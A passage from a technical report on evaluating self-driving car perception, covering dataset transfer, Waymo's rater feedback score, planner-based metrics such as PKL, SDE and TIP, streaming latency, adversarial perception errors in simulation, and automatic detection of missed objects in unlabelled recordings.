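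Suppose a pickup is 5.0 metres long, 2.0 wide and 1.8 high, and the detector draws a box of 4.2 by 1.8 by 1.5 metres inside the true one. Seen from above, the overlap is 7.56 ÷ 10.0 = 0.76, which is above the required 0.7. In three dimensions it is 11.3 ÷ 18.0 = 0.63, which is below 0.7, so the detection counts as a false alarm and the pickup as missed. This would help explain why the KITTI detector scored 45.2 when the researchers judged its boxes only from above.

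When Wang and colleagues gave each detected car its true dimensions but left its position and direction alone, the score rose from 11.9 to 77.1. A car on the road can't look up those dimensions, so they also tried practical corrections:

- Adding the average size difference to every predicted box raised the score only to 16.2, and in some other pairings lowered it. The detector had already adjusted its boxes slightly to the local cars, so the addition could overcorrect them.
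- Resizing the cars in the German training data, including their laser points, and then training further raised the score to 53.3.
- Further training on ten labelled American scenes raised it to 70.9.

Car size therefore accounts for much of the loss, and a small amount of local data recovers most of it. A box that is too short is also less dangerous than no box, because a car following the pickup mainly needs the position of the pickup's rear. A car changing lanes beside the pickup needs its length too.

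Differences in sensors complicate comparisons between countries. Waymo's recordings have about ten times as many laser points per car as those of nuScenes, a dataset from Boston and Singapore. Measured in bird's-eye view, a detector trained on nuScenes scored 73.4 on nuScenes and 78.8 on Waymo's recordings, despite the new locations.

### Comparing datasets by more than hours

These experiments are now old, and newer datasets differ from BDD100K in size and purpose. NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for self-driving cars, advertises 1,727 hours of recordings from 25 countries and more than 2,500 cities. Every clip includes data from several cameras and lidar, and about half also include radar. CoVLA contains 10,000 clips recorded by a front camera in Japan. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much smaller dataset of unusual events that Waymo released in 2025.

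| Dataset | Hours | Places | Sensors | Clip length | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100K | 1,100 | United States | One camera, phone GPS | 40 s | Varied drives from volunteers |
| CoVLA | 83 | Japan | Front camera | 30 s | Mostly ordinary driving |
| WOD-E2E | 22 (12 by Waymo's count) | United States | Eight cameras | 20 s | Rare events |
| NVIDIA's driving set | 1,727 | 25 countries | Cameras, lidar, some radar | 20 s | Wide range of places |

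The WOD-E2E paper reports about 12 hours of driving, but the dataset's 4,021 clips of 20 seconds each add up to about 22 hours. The 2,037 training clips alone last about 11 hours, so Waymo may have counted only those.

NVIDIA's dataset is the broadest of the four, but its 25 countries may be less varied than they sound. When NVIDIA announced the recordings, it planned to cover the United States and 24 European countries, which would account for all 25, so there may be nothing from Asia, Africa or South America. NVIDIA's *CASCADE* adds detailed labels that link road users, traffic controls and actions by cause and effect, but it covers only a little over 2,000 of the 310,895 clips. Such labels could help test whether software can identify why a car ahead has stopped, as well as detect the car.

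A large dataset can contain very few rare events. Waymo estimates that events like those in WOD-E2E make up about 0.03% of driving. If NVIDIA's recordings were ordinary driving, they would include about half an hour of such events, compared with 22 hours in WOD-E2E. By the same reasoning, BDD100K would include 20 minutes. Neither half an hour nor 20 minutes would be enough to compare a detector's performance on, say, loose animals in different weather.

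### How Waymo selected rare events

Waymo started with a large archive of drives by its software and by people. In a case study on 6.4 million miles, automatic rules and a multimodal language model selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or roughly one in every 3,100 of the original miles.

Xu and colleagues sorted the clips into 11 groups, including construction, cyclists, special vehicles and foreign objects. The foreign-object group includes animals, furniture and flooded roads. Waymo's *End-to-End Driving* page shows a flock of birds, a deer at night and a car driving against traffic at 70 mph. Another group, Spotlight, contains hand-picked cases that Waymo found partly by having Google's Gemini model search for particular objects.

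This method can miss perception mistakes because its automatic rules rely on Waymo's own detections, tracks and predictions. If Waymo's software missed a mattress completely, no rule about debris would select the clip. The Gemini searches may recover some of these cases, but only if somebody thought to search for mattresses. WOD-E2E therefore probably has too few of the objects that Waymo's software overlooks. CODA's creators took a similar risk when they used a detector to filter their scenes.

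Waymo's evidence that the clips are unusual comes partly from Gemini, which gave the dataset much higher rarity scores than it gave three other datasets. These scores aren't independent evidence because Gemini models had helped select some of the clips, so the human review is more convincing.

### Scoring a plan against human ratings

In WOD-E2E, an end-to-end system receives camera images, the car's recent motion and an instruction such as "go left", and returns a path for the next five seconds. Many older tests scored a system by the average distance between its path and the one the recorded car took. This penalises a system for safely passing an obstacle on the opposite side from the recorded car. On nuScenes, researchers had found that a system could score well by continuing the car's past motion without using the cameras.

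Waymo instead uses the rater feedback score (RFS). For each test, people choose the moment when an event requires a decision. A model proposes up to 64 paths, and raters select three and score each from 0 to 10. They start at 10 and deduct two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. By those rules alone, a path with one safety fault would score 8. Raters can deduct more for several faults, and presumably do for collisions.

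The software's path gets a rated path's full score if it stays within a box around it. At three seconds, the box extends 1.0 metre to each side and 4.0 metres ahead and behind. At five seconds, these limits are 1.8 and 7.2 metres. They shrink at low speeds, to half below 1.4 metres a second. Outside the box the score becomes

*s* × 0.1^(*e* − 1)

where *s* is the rated path's score and *e* is the error divided by the limit, using whichever direction is worse. The test takes the best result from the three rated paths, averages the values at three and five seconds, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

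Suppose the best path scores 10 and the car starts at 40 km/h, so the full limits apply. If the software's path is 1.2 metres too far left after three seconds, it gets 10 × 0.1^0.2 = 6.3 for that moment. If it is 1.5 metres off after five seconds, it is inside the box and gets 10, so the average is 8.2.

The formula allows for different good decisions, but it doesn't account for where people are standing. If the best path stops 3 metres short of a pedestrian after five seconds, a path that ends 4 metres further on would hit her and could still receive the full score. The inputs could also reveal part of the answer. Waymo told its labellers to choose a moment when the car had already begun to react, so the recent motion given to the software may include the first sign of braking.

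### What the leading systems score

Waymo ranks systems by their average RFS over the 11 groups of clips and limits each entrant to six submissions in 30 days. It hides the answers for the clips used for ranking. According to its *Challenges* page, Waymo has no formal competition in 2026 but has kept the leaderboards open.

*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) got the top score in the 2025 competition with a vision-language model trained to plan driving. *DriveMA* (2026) improved on it with a model that first states an intended action in words. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) adds a controller to NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, which writes out its reasoning before it plans. The controller adjusts how strongly that reasoning influences the path. *GGDriver* (2026) uses no language model and examines the parts of the image along each path it considers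 more closely.

| System | Date | RFS on the hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Poutine | June 2025 | 7.99 |
| DriveMA, larger version | May 2026 | 8.08 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with Seo and Joa's controller | October 2026 | 8.14 |
| GGDriver | November 2026 | 8.11 |

The developers report these scores themselves. The last two differ by only 0.025. If scores on single clips have a standard deviation of about 2, chance would typically move an average over the 1,505 test clips by about 0.05. Comparing systems on the same clips removes some of that noise, but a difference this small is still weak evidence that one system is better.

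The recorded drives score 8.13 on the validation clips, according to Rowe and colleagues. The best systems therefore seem to have reached the level of the original driving, although they were scored on different clips. An average this high can still include a terrible plan, because the minimum score of 4 limits the penalty. A system that scored 8.6 on nine clips and planned to hit a cyclist on the tenth would still average 8.14.

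Systems score lower on harder cases. The smaller version of DriveMA scored 8.06 overall but 7.25 on the Spotlight clips. *GGDriver* lists results for four of the groups, and all ten systems in its comparison did best on construction and worst on cyclists. GGDriver itself scored 8.77 on construction and 7.85 on cyclists. Cyclists may be harder to detect or predict, but the raters may also have given even the best paths in those clips lower scores.

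RFS scores only the planned path, so it can't distinguish between the possible causes of an error. If a system plans to drive through debris, it may have failed to detect the debris, or it may have detected it but treated it as harmless. GGDriver doesn't produce a list of objects that would show which happened.

Transfer between datasets also looks easier than it did in 2020. Rowe and colleagues trained one version of Poutine only on CoVLA's Japanese recordings, in which traffic drives on the left. It scored 7.74 on Waymo's American validation clips, compared with 7.95 for a version trained only on Waymo's data and 8.12 for one trained on both. The original model, with no driving training, scored 5.59. Adding Japanese recordings to Waymo's data improved the score on American clips, which is good evidence for diverse training data.

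But a path score is much more lenient than a strict test of three-dimensional boxes. A system could misread an American sign and still get a perfect score if the sign didn't affect the path over the next five seconds. The Japanese set was also more than seven times as large as Waymo's training set, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the country.

Seo and Joa tested Alpamayo 1.5 on Waymo data, which was recorded with a different car and camera arrangement from those used in the model's training data. They used fixed geometric rules to convert Waymo's images and adapt the planned path. Without further training, the model scored 8.24 on 358 validation frames. Their controller, trained on other Waymo frames, raised the score to 8.30. Some differences between recording cars evidently need only a geometric correction.

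### Conditions nobody recorded or tagged

A dataset can reveal a weakness only if testers can group the relevant recordings. BDD100K has no tag for low sun, a condition mentioned in the investigation of Tesla's crashes. Suppose 1% of the images have low sun, and a detector finds 80% of objects in ordinary images but only 40% in these. Its overall detection rate would be 79.6%, too close to 80% for anyone to notice the problem. With a tag, testers could see from the same recordings that the rate halves in low sun.

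More tags help only so far, because they divide the images into smaller groups. BDD100K's six kinds of weather, six scenes and three times of day make 108 combinations. If its 10,000 validation images were evenly spread, each combination would have about 93, but the spread is uneven. There may be thousands of images of city streets on clear days and hardly any of tunnels on snowy dawns.

Large archives also need automatic tags, and these can be wrong. When Yu and colleagues trained a network to tag weather and scenes, it averaged only around 50 to 60% accuracy. Newer models probably do better, but if a tagger labels many dry roads as wet, the drop in perception accuracy on wet roads will look smaller than it is.

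Other gaps come from who recorded the data and where. Nexar's drivers spent most of their time in populous areas, so a test on their clips can't measure how a detector performs on roads they never used. A list of weather conditions and scene types also wouldn't have led anyone to collect examples of pickups being towed backwards at an angle. Testers can add such a case once they know about it, as they could after Waymo's collisions in Phoenix.

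### When the car's own actions change the scene

Recorded images also stop being valid once the software would have driven differently from the human driver. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres a second when its driver brakes at 3 metres per second squared for a cyclist. In the next two seconds it covers 22 metres. Software that failed to detect the cyclist and kept its speed would have covered 28, and the recording doesn't show the view from 6 metres further ahead. It also doesn't show how the cyclist would have reacted to the faster car, which they might have seen and stopped for.

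RFS avoids part of this problem by scoring one five-second plan without carrying it out. So it can't measure whether small errors build up, or whether the software recovers when it gets a better view. To measure those, testers need a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions determine what its sensors receive next.

The results are much less impressive in closed loop. GGDriver succeeded on only 45% of 220 short simulated routes, although this was the best result among the systems compared. It was weakest at giving way. The scenes are artificial and GGDriver's developers trained it separately for them, so the figure can't be converted into a failure rate on real roads.

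Seo and Joa used a more realistic simulator, which reconstructs real drives and generates new images from wherever the simulated car goes. Alpamayo 1.5 stayed on the road and avoided at-fault collisions in 252 of 300 scenes, each about 10 seconds long. With their controller, it did so in 262, and at-fault collisions fell from 13 to 7. They ran each scene only once, so part of the improvement may be luck.

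## Scoring a test so that dangerous mistakes show

A closed-loop test can show whether a missed cyclist leads to a collision, but it requires a complete driving system and a simulator. Testers score most detectors on recordings, usually by average precision (AP), which gives every missed object of a class the same weight.

Suppose a test contains 500 cars and 50 pedestrians. One detector misses ten cars parked 80 metres away in a side street, and another misses one child standing in the lane 25 metres ahead. If neither produces false alarms, average precision (AP) for each class is the share of its objects that the detector finds.

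| Detector | Cars found | Pedestrians found | AP, cars | AP, pedestrians | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses parked cars | 490 of 500 | 50 of 50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Misses the child | 500 of 500 | 49 of 50 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Publishing scores for each class would help a little. But the second detector would get the same scores if it had missed a man walking away on the far pavement.

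### Comparing the plans

One solution is to measure how much an error would change the car's driving. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural-network planner on about 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths from nuScenes. The network receives a map and the objects from the past two seconds. It divides the area around the car into squares 0.3 metres wide and estimates the probability that the car will be in each square at a series of moments over the next four seconds.

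Testers run this planner twice, first with the true objects and then with the detector's. The score, called planning KL-divergence (PKL), measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are:

PKL = Σ *P* ln(*P* ÷ *Q*), summed over all squares and all future moments

Here *P* is the probability of a square given the true objects, and *Q* is its probability given the detected ones. A perfect detector scores 0, and higher scores are worse.

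Suppose there are only two squares, one short of the child and one beyond her. With the child in the scene, the planner gives them probabilities of 90% and 10%. Without her, it gives 10% and 90%. PKL is then 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76. If missing a distant parked car only changes the probabilities from 10% and 90% to 9% and 91%, PKL is about 0.0006. Missing the child therefore scores about 3,000 times as high as missing the car, although nobody programmed the planner to treat children as more important.

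In tests on nuScenes, removing nearby or fast vehicles made PKL much worse but hardly changed the nuScenes detection score (NDS), which combines AP with errors in position, size, direction and speed. Philion and colleagues then showed people pairs of short animations for which NDS and PKL gave opposite rankings of how dangerous the errors were. People's judgments matched PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses. Some people apparently misunderstood the task, since they commented on collisions that weren't in the animations. The survey also measured intuitions about danger rather than actual crashes.

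PKL would also change which detector wins a competition. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (Guo, Caesar and colleagues, 2020) applied it to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. The PKL and AP rankings had a correlation of 0.93 across all entries, but only 0.47 among the strongest detectors. AP is therefore good enough to separate bad detectors from good ones, but much less useful for choosing between good ones.

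Unlike AP, PKL requires a fixed confidence threshold, as a real car does. For one lidar detector, Guo and colleagues found a PKL of 1.35 with no threshold, 0.77 with a threshold of 0.3 for cars, and 2.61 with a threshold of 0.9. So PKL can help engineers choose a threshold as well as a detector.

### Measuring the gap

A planner mostly needs an accurate estimate of how much room the car has, and box overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), is a poor measure of that. Suppose a car will pass a parked van 2 metres wide with half a metre to spare. One detector draws a box of the right size but 0.3 metres too far from the car's path. The IoU is 0.74, enough to pass the usual requirement of 0.7 for vehicles, but the planner would calculate 0.8 metres of room instead of 0.5. Another detector places the near side of the van exactly but makes the box 0.7 metres too narrow on the far side. Its IoU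 is 0.65, so it fails, although the error wouldn't affect the car.

Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*, who worked at Waymo and Google, proposed the support distance error (SDE) instead. They measure the shortest distance from the object's surface to the line along which the car is heading, and from its surface to a second line across the car's centre. They compare both distances with the ones calculated from the detector's box:

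SDE = the larger of |sideways error| and |lengthways error|

For the van, the first detector's SDE is 0.3 metres and the second's is zero. Testers can also calculate SDE for a later point on the car's route, which matters for objects the car will approach.

To check whether SDE relates to collisions, Deng and colleagues enlarged the car's outline by 80% and looked for moments when it would touch an object. The average IoU was 0.903 when the true shape and the detector's box gave the same result about contact, and 0.904 when only one of them showed contact, so IoU did not distinguish the two cases. The average SDE was 11 centimetres in the first case and 16 in the second.

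SDE alone ignores missed objects, so the researchers also built it into a version of AP. This version counts a detection as correct only if its SDE is below 20 centimetres, and it weights each object by 1 ÷ distance³, so closer objects count more. The simple detector PointPillars scored 0.817 on this measure, above the more sophisticated PV-RCNN at 0.808. Under ordinary AP, PV-RCNN scored higher, by 0.797 to 0.720.

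The distance weighting is crude, though. An object 5 metres away counts 216 times as much as one 30 metres away, even if the near one is parked behind the car and the far one is a child in its lane. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (Li and Yang, 2023) makes a similar criticism. In its test, the distance-weighted score was the same whether the missed vehicle was in front of the car or behind it, whereas PKL ignored the one behind.

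### Counting delay as error

Ordinary tests let a detector take as long as it likes over each image. On the road, the scene changes while it is working. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, devised a test that counts this delay as error:

1. Play the video at its real speed.
2. At each frame, take the latest result that the system has finished.
3. Compare it with the true objects in the current frame, not the frame that the system processed.

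The test applies AP to the pairs (*y*ᵢ, *ŷ*ⱼ), where *y*ᵢ is the true scene at frame *i* and *ŷ*ⱼ is the last result the system finished before that frame.

The most accurate existing detector tested on city driving video at 30 frames a second took 700 milliseconds per image. Counting that delay lowered its AP from 38.0 to 6.2. Each result stays in use until the next one is ready, so the latest result was between about 0.7 and 1.4 seconds old. In that time, a pedestrian walking across the view at 1.4 metres a second moves about a metre or more, so the old box no longer overlaps her.

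| System | Time per image | AP with delay counted |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate detector | 700 ms | 6.2 |
| Fast detector on small images | 31 ms | 6.0 |
| Intermediate detector | 57 ms | 12.0 |
| The same, with better timing | 57 ms | 13.0 |
| The same, with timing and forecasting | 57 ms | 16.7 |
| The same on larger images, with timing and forecasting | 93 ms | 17.8 |

The fast detector keeps up with the video but misses too much to do better than the slow one. With better timing, the system sometimes waits for a new frame instead of starting on one that is already old. Forecasting, which updates each box with a tracker's prediction, helped the intermediate detector more than any other single addition. Even with unlimited simulated processors, the best result was only 20.3.

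The figures depend on the graphics processor used, which was ordinary even in 2020, so a modern car should lose less accuracy to delay. On any hardware, though, the test could penalize delay least when a collision is coming, which is when delay matters most. An object on a collision course stays in nearly the same part of the image and mostly just grows, so a box from an earlier frame may still overlap it well.

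*Context-Aware Streaming Perception in Dynamic Environments* (2022) confirmed that delay has the same effect on tracking, and found that the best balance between speed and accuracy depends on the surroundings. A system can also become too specialised in passing the test. *DaDe* (2022) warns that a detector trained to always predict the next frame can fail if processing takes longer than expected, because it can't predict further ahead.

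### Errors that score well and cause crashes

A perception system can have a good average score even over a single short drive and still make a fatal error. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues, 2023), from the British self-driving company Five AI, searched for such errors in the driving simulator CARLA, using a simple tracker and two planners in five traffic situations.

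They first made the test system reasonably robust. They modelled the typical errors of BEVFusion, a leading detector that uses cameras and lidar, and adjusted the system until 100 random samples of those errors caused no collisions in any of the five situations. Then they searched for errors that did cause one, in two phases:

1. Hide one vehicle from the planner for the whole drive. If the car crashes, repeatedly halve the range of possible start and end times to find the shortest disappearance that still causes a crash.
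2. Randomly restore some of the missing detections and add small errors in position and direction. Keep a change only if the perception score improves and the car still crashes.

The table gives the highest-scoring errors they found when they used NDS as the perception score. Its maximum is 1.

| Situation | Missed detections | Correct detections | Average position error | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
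| Left turn across traffic | 1 | 389 | 6 cm | 0.98 |
| Right turn into traffic | 27 | 600 | 2 cm | 0.97 |
| Overtaking a stopped vehicle | 22 | 706 | 10 cm | 0.96 |
| Following a vehicle that overtakes | 67 | 615 | under 1 cm | 0.94 |
| Following a vehicle in lane | 148 | 327 | 6 cm | 0.81 |

In the left turn, one missed detection and a few centimetres of error at the wrong moments were enough to cause a crash. Most of the errors in the study scored better than 99% of BEVFusion's results on the real recordings set aside for comparison. Vehicles that weren't involved in the crash were usually detected perfectly, which kept the average score high.

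Some of the errors caused tracking mistakes because they changed over time. If a detector's position error grows by 5 centimetres with each scan, at ten scans a second, a stationary vehicle appears to move at half a metre a second. Each of these errors looks trivial when scans are scored one at a time.

Sadeghi and colleagues can't tell how often such errors would happen on the road. When they changed the errors slightly at random, most of the crashes soon disappeared while the perception scores stayed high, so a crash required a fairly exact combination of errors. But the errors were quite likely under their model of BEVFusion, and a hundred random samples could easily miss a combination that occurs once in a thousand drives. The simulation was also limited to vehicles, and the other vehicles didn't react to the car. The study is good evidence that a high score doesn't guarantee safe driving,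 but it doesn't show that real cars often crash this way.

### Dependence on the planner

Deng and colleagues object to PKL, a planner-based score, because a different planner, or the same one trained differently, could give inconsistent scores. The problem is serious if the planner itself overlooks a hazard. In 2018, Uber's software treated the pedestrian in Tempe as stationary beside the car's path for most of her crossing. If the detector had missed her completely during that time, the plan would hardly have changed, and a planner-based score would have been nearly perfect.

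Li and Yang, of the self-driving company QCraft, accept that the scores depend on the planner but don't think this is necessarily a drawback. They advise testers to validate the planner first and to compare only scores from the same planner. One of their examples shows why some dependence is reasonable. A car travelling at 14 metres a second brakes gently and needs about 30 metres to stop. The worst place for it to miss a stationary vehicle is 30 metres ahead, where detection would just have prevented a collision. A car that brakes harder can stop in about 20 metres, so for that car, detecting a vehicle 25 metres ahead can also prevent a collision.

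The same example shows a weakness in their score. A missed vehicle at 20 metres scores as less serious for the gently braking car because a collision is unavoidable. But steady braking over those 20 metres would have reduced the impact speed from 14 to about 8 metres a second, which could save a life. The planner's costs evidently gave too little weight to that difference.

Li and Yang mainly object that PKL measures a change in behaviour instead of the harm. A wide detour around a cone that isn't there changes the plan a lot but may be harmless, while a small swerve may hit something. Their own score, TIP, uses the costs that the planner assigns to each possible action. Suppose hitting a cone has a cost of 10 and braking hard has a cost of 5. The cone is really at the side of the road, so driving on has a cost of 0, which is 5 better than braking. If the detector puts the cone in the car's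 path, driving on has a cost of 10, which is 5 worse than braking. The error has reduced the advantage of the right action by 10, so TIP is −10. When there are several alternatives, testers use the one with the largest reduction. When TIP and PKL disagreed about which of two scenes had the worse error, ten human drivers agreed with TIP's ranking 61% of the time, a fairly small advantage.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates, without using a planner, how much effort the car would need to avoid a collision after each error. For example, a car travelling at 14 metres a second needs to brake at 14² ÷ (2 × 28) = 3.5 metres per second squared to stop for a child 28 metres ahead. If the detector finds her only at 14 metres, the car must brake at 7 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit on a dry road. If the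 detector misses a car in a side street, no braking is needed to avoid it.

Other recent scores also rely on rules about which errors are dangerous. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe misses from unsafe ones and leaves out hidden objects and those with little effect on the car's path. *EPSM* (2025) combines object detection with lane detection, since an object's danger depends partly on which lane it is in. These scores are easier to compare between companies than PKL, but their rules can be wrong too. A company testing its own car should probably use both a score based on its own planner and a planner-free score, because an error that either one flags is worth investigating.

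### What an average hides

Splitting an ordinary score by distance can be as revealing as splitting it by weather or time of day. Suppose a test has 100 objects near the car and 900 far away. One detector finds 99% of the near objects and 60% of the far ones, or 64% overall. Another finds 90% and 65%, or 67.5% overall. The second scores higher overall but misses ten near objects, while the first misses one. Deng and colleagues found that distant objects typically dominate average precision (AP) because there are more of them.

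How far away a detector must recognise a hazard depends on road conditions. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judge whether detectors recognise a stop sign while the car still has room to stop. At 30 mph with a one-second reaction time, they calculate a stopping distance of about 26 metres on dry asphalt and 51 metres on wet. A detector that first recognises the sign at 40 metres therefore passes in dry weather and fails in the wet, even if rain doesn't affect how well it detects the sign. In their experiments, which were mostly simulated, poor light from fog or a low sun reduced the detectors' performance most.

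As with BDD100K's night clips, a comparison between conditions can mislead if the scenes differ in other ways. Guo and colleagues report these results for the lidar detector mentioned earlier:

| Scenes | AP (higher is better) | PKL (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Rain | 0.42 | 1.12 |
| Night | 0.37 | 0.30 |

The detector has its worst AP at night but its best (lowest) PKL. Guo and colleagues suggest that planning is easier at night because the scenes contain fewer objects, especially pedestrians. So the low PKL isn't evidence that the detector works well in the dark, and a pedestrian who did appear might be in more danger.

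The order of the errors matters too. A detector that misses every fifth image of a pedestrian and one that misses 20 in a row out of 100 both have a detection rate of 80%. At ten images a second, the first misses the pedestrian for 0.1 seconds at a time, and the second for two seconds. A tracker can fill in the short gaps, but a car moving at 14 metres a second travels 28 metres during the long one.

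Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues tested this in simulation with Apollo, an open-source driving system, in *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). When the car followed another vehicle towards a red light, detecting that vehicle more often reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the longest gap in detection had a much larger effect. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore tried a version of NDS that penalises the longest run of missed detections. Their search still found crashes with high scores, but these had fewer missed detections and generally larger position errors.

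Piazzoni and colleagues also simulated a pedestrian crossing the road, and the car detected her in every image. The tracker sometimes failed to link her to earlier detections and treated her as a new object. As the chance of such a failure approached 50% per image, the system could no longer estimate her velocity, and the car didn't brake for her. Her detection rate was still 100%, so testers would need to score tracking separately to find the fault.

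### From scores to the road

Nobody appears to have published evidence that improving any of these scores reduces crashes or near misses on real roads. The evidence so far comes from human judgements and simulations. All the scores also rely on the test's labels being correct, although some are wrong.

Li and Yang came close to a direct test when they scored their own lidar detector after each of 15 rounds of training. NDS tended to keep rising, while PKL and TIP improved little after the seventh round. PKL and TIP indicated that versions from the middle of training would drive better than the last one. QCraft had cars on the road, but Li and Yang report no road test of these versions. They say that in most cases only large-scale road tests can settle whether a change to perception improves driving.

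A company could take several software versions that it has already driven, score each on the same recordings, and check whether the scores predicted how often safety drivers had to prevent a collision caused by a perception mistake. The versions would need to have driven similar routes in similar weather with similar planners. Otherwise, the comparison could reflect those differences instead. Waymo and Tesla probably have enough data to try this, but outsiders don't.

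## Finding mistakes in recordings that nobody has labelled

Average precision, PKL and most other scores compare a system's output with the true objects, which people usually have to label by hand. A fleet records far more than people can label. If 1,000 cars each have eight cameras that take ten images a second for ten hours a day, they produce 2.9 billion images a day. At a minute per image, labelling one day's images would take six million people a full working day. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* that Tesla's fleet would see over 100 times more images in a day than were in the largest image dataset of the time.

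Labelling a random sample is affordable but finds few serious mistakes. If one image in 100,000 shows a missed pedestrian close to the car, a sample of 100,000 images would contain about one such image. Engineers therefore also use automatic checks to flag clips with signs of a mistake, and people review only those clips.

A check's precision is easy to measure because reviewers look at the clips it flags anyway. Its detection rate is harder to measure because finding the mistakes it didn't flag requires labels. Researchers therefore mostly report precision.

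### Cars that disappear for a few frames

Ramanagopal, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Failing to Learn*, built what they believed was the first complete system for finding a detector's mistakes in unlabelled driving images. It looks only for missed cars. Its main check relies on temporal consistency:

1. A tracker carries each car's box forward from one image to the next.
2. The software matches these boxes to the detector's new ones, requiring an overlap of at least 50%.
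3. Any tracked box without a match becomes a candidate for a missed car.
4. A classifier judges each candidate from 12 simple features, such as its size, its position and how much other boxes overlap it.

The classifier is necessary because trackers make mistakes too, such as following one car with two boxes.

Suppose a detector finds a car in frames 1 to 10, misses it in frames 11 to 13 and finds it again in frame 14. The left edge of the car's box is at pixel 400 in frame 10 and moves 5 pixels to the right per frame. The tracker predicts that the edge will be at 405, 410 and 415 in the next three frames. The detector reports no box at those positions, so the check produces three candidates. In frame 14 the detector reports a box with its left edge at 420, which matches the track again.

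Now suppose the detector misses a second car in every frame. The tracker never starts a track for it, so the check has nothing to compare with the detector's output and treats that part of the road as empty. Ramanagopal and colleagues acknowledge this limit. The check therefore works best on objects the detector nearly recognises, and worst on those it may not recognise at all, such as an overturned truck.

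If a car pulling out of a driveway is visible for several frames before the system first detects it in frame 40, a tracker that runs forwards can't flag those misses, because it has no track of the car yet. With a recording, engineers can also run the tracker backwards from frame 40 to look for them.

The researchers' other check compares images from two cameras mounted side by side. A nearby object appears in slightly different places in the two images, and the shift depends on its distance. With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a car 35 metres away shifts by 700 × 0.5 ÷ 35 = 10 pixels. The software measures the shift at each box in the right image and moves the box by that amount to find its place in the left image. If the detector reported no car there, the box becomes a candidate mistake. This check can catch a car that the detector misses in the left image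 throughout a recording, but only if the detector finds it in the right image. Since the two views are almost identical, the detector will often miss the car in both.

Ramanagopal and colleagues trained the system on images from a computer game and tested it on real recordings from KITTI. In the table, AP measures how well the system separates real misses from false candidates.

| Detector | Over time, all candidates | Over time, with classifier | Between cameras, all candidates | Between cameras, with classifier |
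|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| RRC, the most accurate | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

The AP of 0.94 covers only the candidates. A missed car that never became a candidate doesn't lower the score, so the score doesn't show what share of all missed cars the system found.

They also found that adding the flagged cars to RRC's detections raised its F1 score from 84.0% to 87.5%. This score combines precision *P* and detection rate *R* as 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*). If nearly all the reported cars were real, the detection rate rose from about 72% to 78%, and the two checks would have recovered only about a fifth of the cars that the detector had missed.

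The overlap between the checks gives a higher estimate of the share of errors they find. For RRC on KITTI, the check over time flagged 1,335 errors and the check between cameras flagged 1,509, with 493 in common. If the checks were independent and every flag correct, the total number of errors would be about 1,335 × 1,509 ÷ 493 ≈ 4,090, and the checks together would have found 58% of them. A gap between 58% and a fifth would be expected if the checks tend to miss the same errors. Both use the same detector, so both miss any car that it never detects.

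The researchers also ran the system on unlabelled recordings from Oxford and mapped the flagged errors. Some junctions had about twice as many errors per image as others that looked similar. The map could help testers find difficult places, although a junction may have more errors simply because more cars pass through it.

### Rules about persistence

Objects can also behave suspiciously in ways other than disappearing. In *Evaluating Perception Systems for Autonomous Vehicles Using Quality Temporal Logic*, Dokhanchi, Amor and colleagues (2018) proposed a formal language for expectations about how objects behave over time. According to Arizona State University's patent on the method, *Systems and methods for evaluating perception systems for autonomous vehicles*, the input is a list of objects for each frame, and each object has an identity number, a class, a confidence and a box.

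One example in *Spatio Temporal Logics for Analyzing and Querying Perception Systems* concerns cyclists. Whenever the detector reports a cyclist with a confidence above 0.7, it should still report the same object as a cyclist, with a confidence above 0.6, over the next five frames. In symbols:

□(*x*. ∀*id*@*x*, (C(*x*, *id*) = Cyclist ∧ P(*x*, *id*) > 0.7) → □(*y*. (*x* ≤ *y* ∧ *y* ≤ *x* + 5) → (C(*y*, *id*) = Cyclist ∧ P(*y*, *id*) > 0.6)))

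Here □ means "always", *x* and *y* are frames, C is an object's class and P its confidence. The software returns the margin by which the recording satisfies the rule. Suppose the detector reports a cyclist with confidence 0.80, and then 0.82, 0.75, 0.64, 0.71 and 0.69. The lowest confidence, 0.64, is 0.04 above the limit of 0.60, so the result is 0.04. If the 0.64 were 0.55, the result would be −0.05 and the software would flag the clip.

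A rule like this suits mistakes such as the one Uber's system made in Tempe, where it changed the pedestrian's class from bicycle to "other" while still tracking her. A similar rule for bicycles would have flagged the change without anyone labelling her, if the system's confidence was high enough.

Strict rules flag harmless changes too, so the researchers relaxed this one to also accept a pedestrian within 40 pixels of the cyclist's earlier position. This allows for a cyclist who gets off and walks, but it also misses some cases where a detector wrongly labels a moving cyclist as a pedestrian, which could lead to a bad prediction. The rules also assume that every object keeps its identity number, so a correct detector can fail if a tracker swaps two people's numbers.

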